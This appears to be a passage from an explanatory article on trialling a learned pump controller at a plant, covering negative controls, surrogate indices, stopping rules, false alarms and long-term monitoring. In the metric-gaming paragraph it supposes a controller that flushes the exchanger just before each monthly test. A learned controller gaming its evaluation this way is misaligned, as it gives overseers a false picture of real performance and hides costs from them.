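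A second exchanger that draws water from the same river through its own full-speed pump meets both conditions. If it also fouls faster during the trial, the river is probably dirtier. The office lighting meets only the first, because silt can't affect it. An exchanger that reuses the warm water from the slow one meets only the second.

Suppose the exchanger pumped at full speed loses 2 percent of its heat transfer and the one pumped slowly loses 5 percent. If the dirty river affects both equally, slow pumping accounts for about 3 percentage points of the loss. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what counts as no change, so that nobody can dismiss an unwelcome 2 percent loss afterwards.

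Passing the check doesn't prove the trial is sound. *Negative controls* points out that two opposite biases can cancel and produce a reassuring result. In the plant, the effects of dirtier water and cooler weather might cancel in this way.

The same kind of check can detect the effect of extra staff attention. If engineers find more leaks than usual on the slowed pump, and just as many extra leaks on nearby equipment that the controller doesn't affect, they are probably just looking more closely. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* cautions that new treatments may have unknown effects, which makes it difficult to choose an outcome that the treatment doesn't affect. An untried control strategy may likewise affect equipment that engineers assumed it wouldn't.

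### Early indicators of long-term effects

Online companies also want to learn long-term results from short trials. Some use a surrogate index, which relies on past records to predict the long-term outcome from early measurements. In a plant, engineers might predict the date of the next cleaning from the loss of heat transfer after a month.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three usual assumptions. The first is that the trial compares like with like. The second, surrogacy, is that the early measurements carry all the information the treatment provides about the long-term outcome. The third, comparability, is that early and late results are related in the same way in the trial as in the past records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that comparability is hard to satisfy because past and new data may differ greatly.

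An index fitted to past plant records is especially likely to predict wrongly under a novel strategy. In the silt model described earlier, slow pumping leaves less deposit than fast pumping after 30 days but more after a year. If the index was fitted to full-speed records, it would therefore predict a later cleaning for slow pumping, when the exchanger actually needs an earlier one.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

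The exceptions seem to be cases where the measurements left out a harm. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that kept low-quality content out of their feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so few of those tests provide long-term evidence.

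They also describe a failure they call metric gaming. A company might find that people who are active at seven days are usually still active at 60, and start sending a notification every seven days. Activity at day seven rises, but it no longer predicts activity at day 60. Similarly, a plant that rewards its controller for good results on a monthly heat-transfer test could get a controller that flushes the exchanger just before each test.

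Learning an index from trials alone takes at least as many long trials as the index has indicators, and most plants have run few long trials or none. Physical reasoning about silt or steel can partly make up for this shortage, because it gives engineers reason to expect a relation to hold under new conditions. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

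### Stopping rules and false alarms

A drop from 50 to 26 kW is obvious on the first day. If the owners end the trial as soon as the saving is statistically significant, they will end it before the disputed cost can appear. The slowest important indicator should set the length instead. For the pump, with daily noise of 1 percent, engineers might fix these rules in advance for a 90-day trial:

- Return to full speed at once if vibration passes the manufacturer's limit or the discharge passes the permitted temperature.
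- Check the fouling rate on days 30, 60 and 90 only. Stop if its confidence interval lies wholly above 0.13 percent a day.
- Move to the next stage on day 90 if the interval lies wholly below 0.13 and the other indicators are acceptable.
- If the interval still includes 0.13 on day 90, extend the trial once, by 60 days, and then return to full speed unless the result is clear.

After 47 days, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.02 on either side of the measured rate. A rate of 0.16 would then justify stopping, and a rate of 0.08, which means cleaning every eight months, would be encouraging.

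Fixed test dates matter because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If engineers test an accumulating average at the 5 percent level on ten evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. They can allow for the repeated tests by using a wider interval at each one.

Watching many indicators also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent indicators, each tested once at the 5 percent level, give a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, a medical study, reports 18 tests on outcomes that should not have differed. Four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and so raised it from 0.007 to 0.126.

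With ten indicators, engineers could test each at the 0.5 percent level, which lengthens the 47 days to 56. They could also choose one or two main indicators in advance and treat an alarm from any other as a reason to inspect. The second approach is better when an inspection is cheap and the damage would be expensive. Limits that protect people need no significance test.

### What an instrument is worth

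The value of a measurement depends on how the owners would learn the same thing without it. Suppose they think slow pumping is equally likely to require cleaning every four months or every eight. If they adopt it without measuring anything and cleaning is needed after four months, they will discover their mistake then, when it has cost them about €2,900. The chance of this is one half, so even a perfect fouling monitor would save them only about €1,450 on average.

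Instruments are easier to justify for damage that gives no warning, such as corrosion, because a leak may cost far more than a set of probes. Money for instruments should therefore go first to detecting serious costs that would otherwise go unnoticed. Existing data on valve positions, electricity use and maintenance hours cost little to record, so there is rarely a reason to leave them out.

### Monitoring after adoption

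Kumar and colleagues found that a power station's reliability in its early years is a poor indicator of the damage from starts and stops. Failures can later increase very rapidly. NREL describes a plant whose equivalent forced outage rate, a measure of unreliability, was 32 percent in 2004, and attributes this to hidden damage from cycling in the 1990s. A trial in the 1990s that measured only outages could easily have missed that damage.

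Accounting can also hide such costs. According to EPRI Journal's *Understanding the Price of Flexible Operations*, older estimates of the cost of cycling included start-up fuel, extra staff hours and lower efficiency. More recent work also counts shorter component life and the outages caused by component failures.

Owners who adopt a learned controller should keep measuring the slow indicators after the trial ends. They can measure wall thickness at the same marked spots at every shutdown, replace the coupons, and inspect the exchanger before it is cleaned. They also need to record each new controller version and each recalibration with these results. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a thin pipe in the fifth year will not know which strategy or sensor to suspect.
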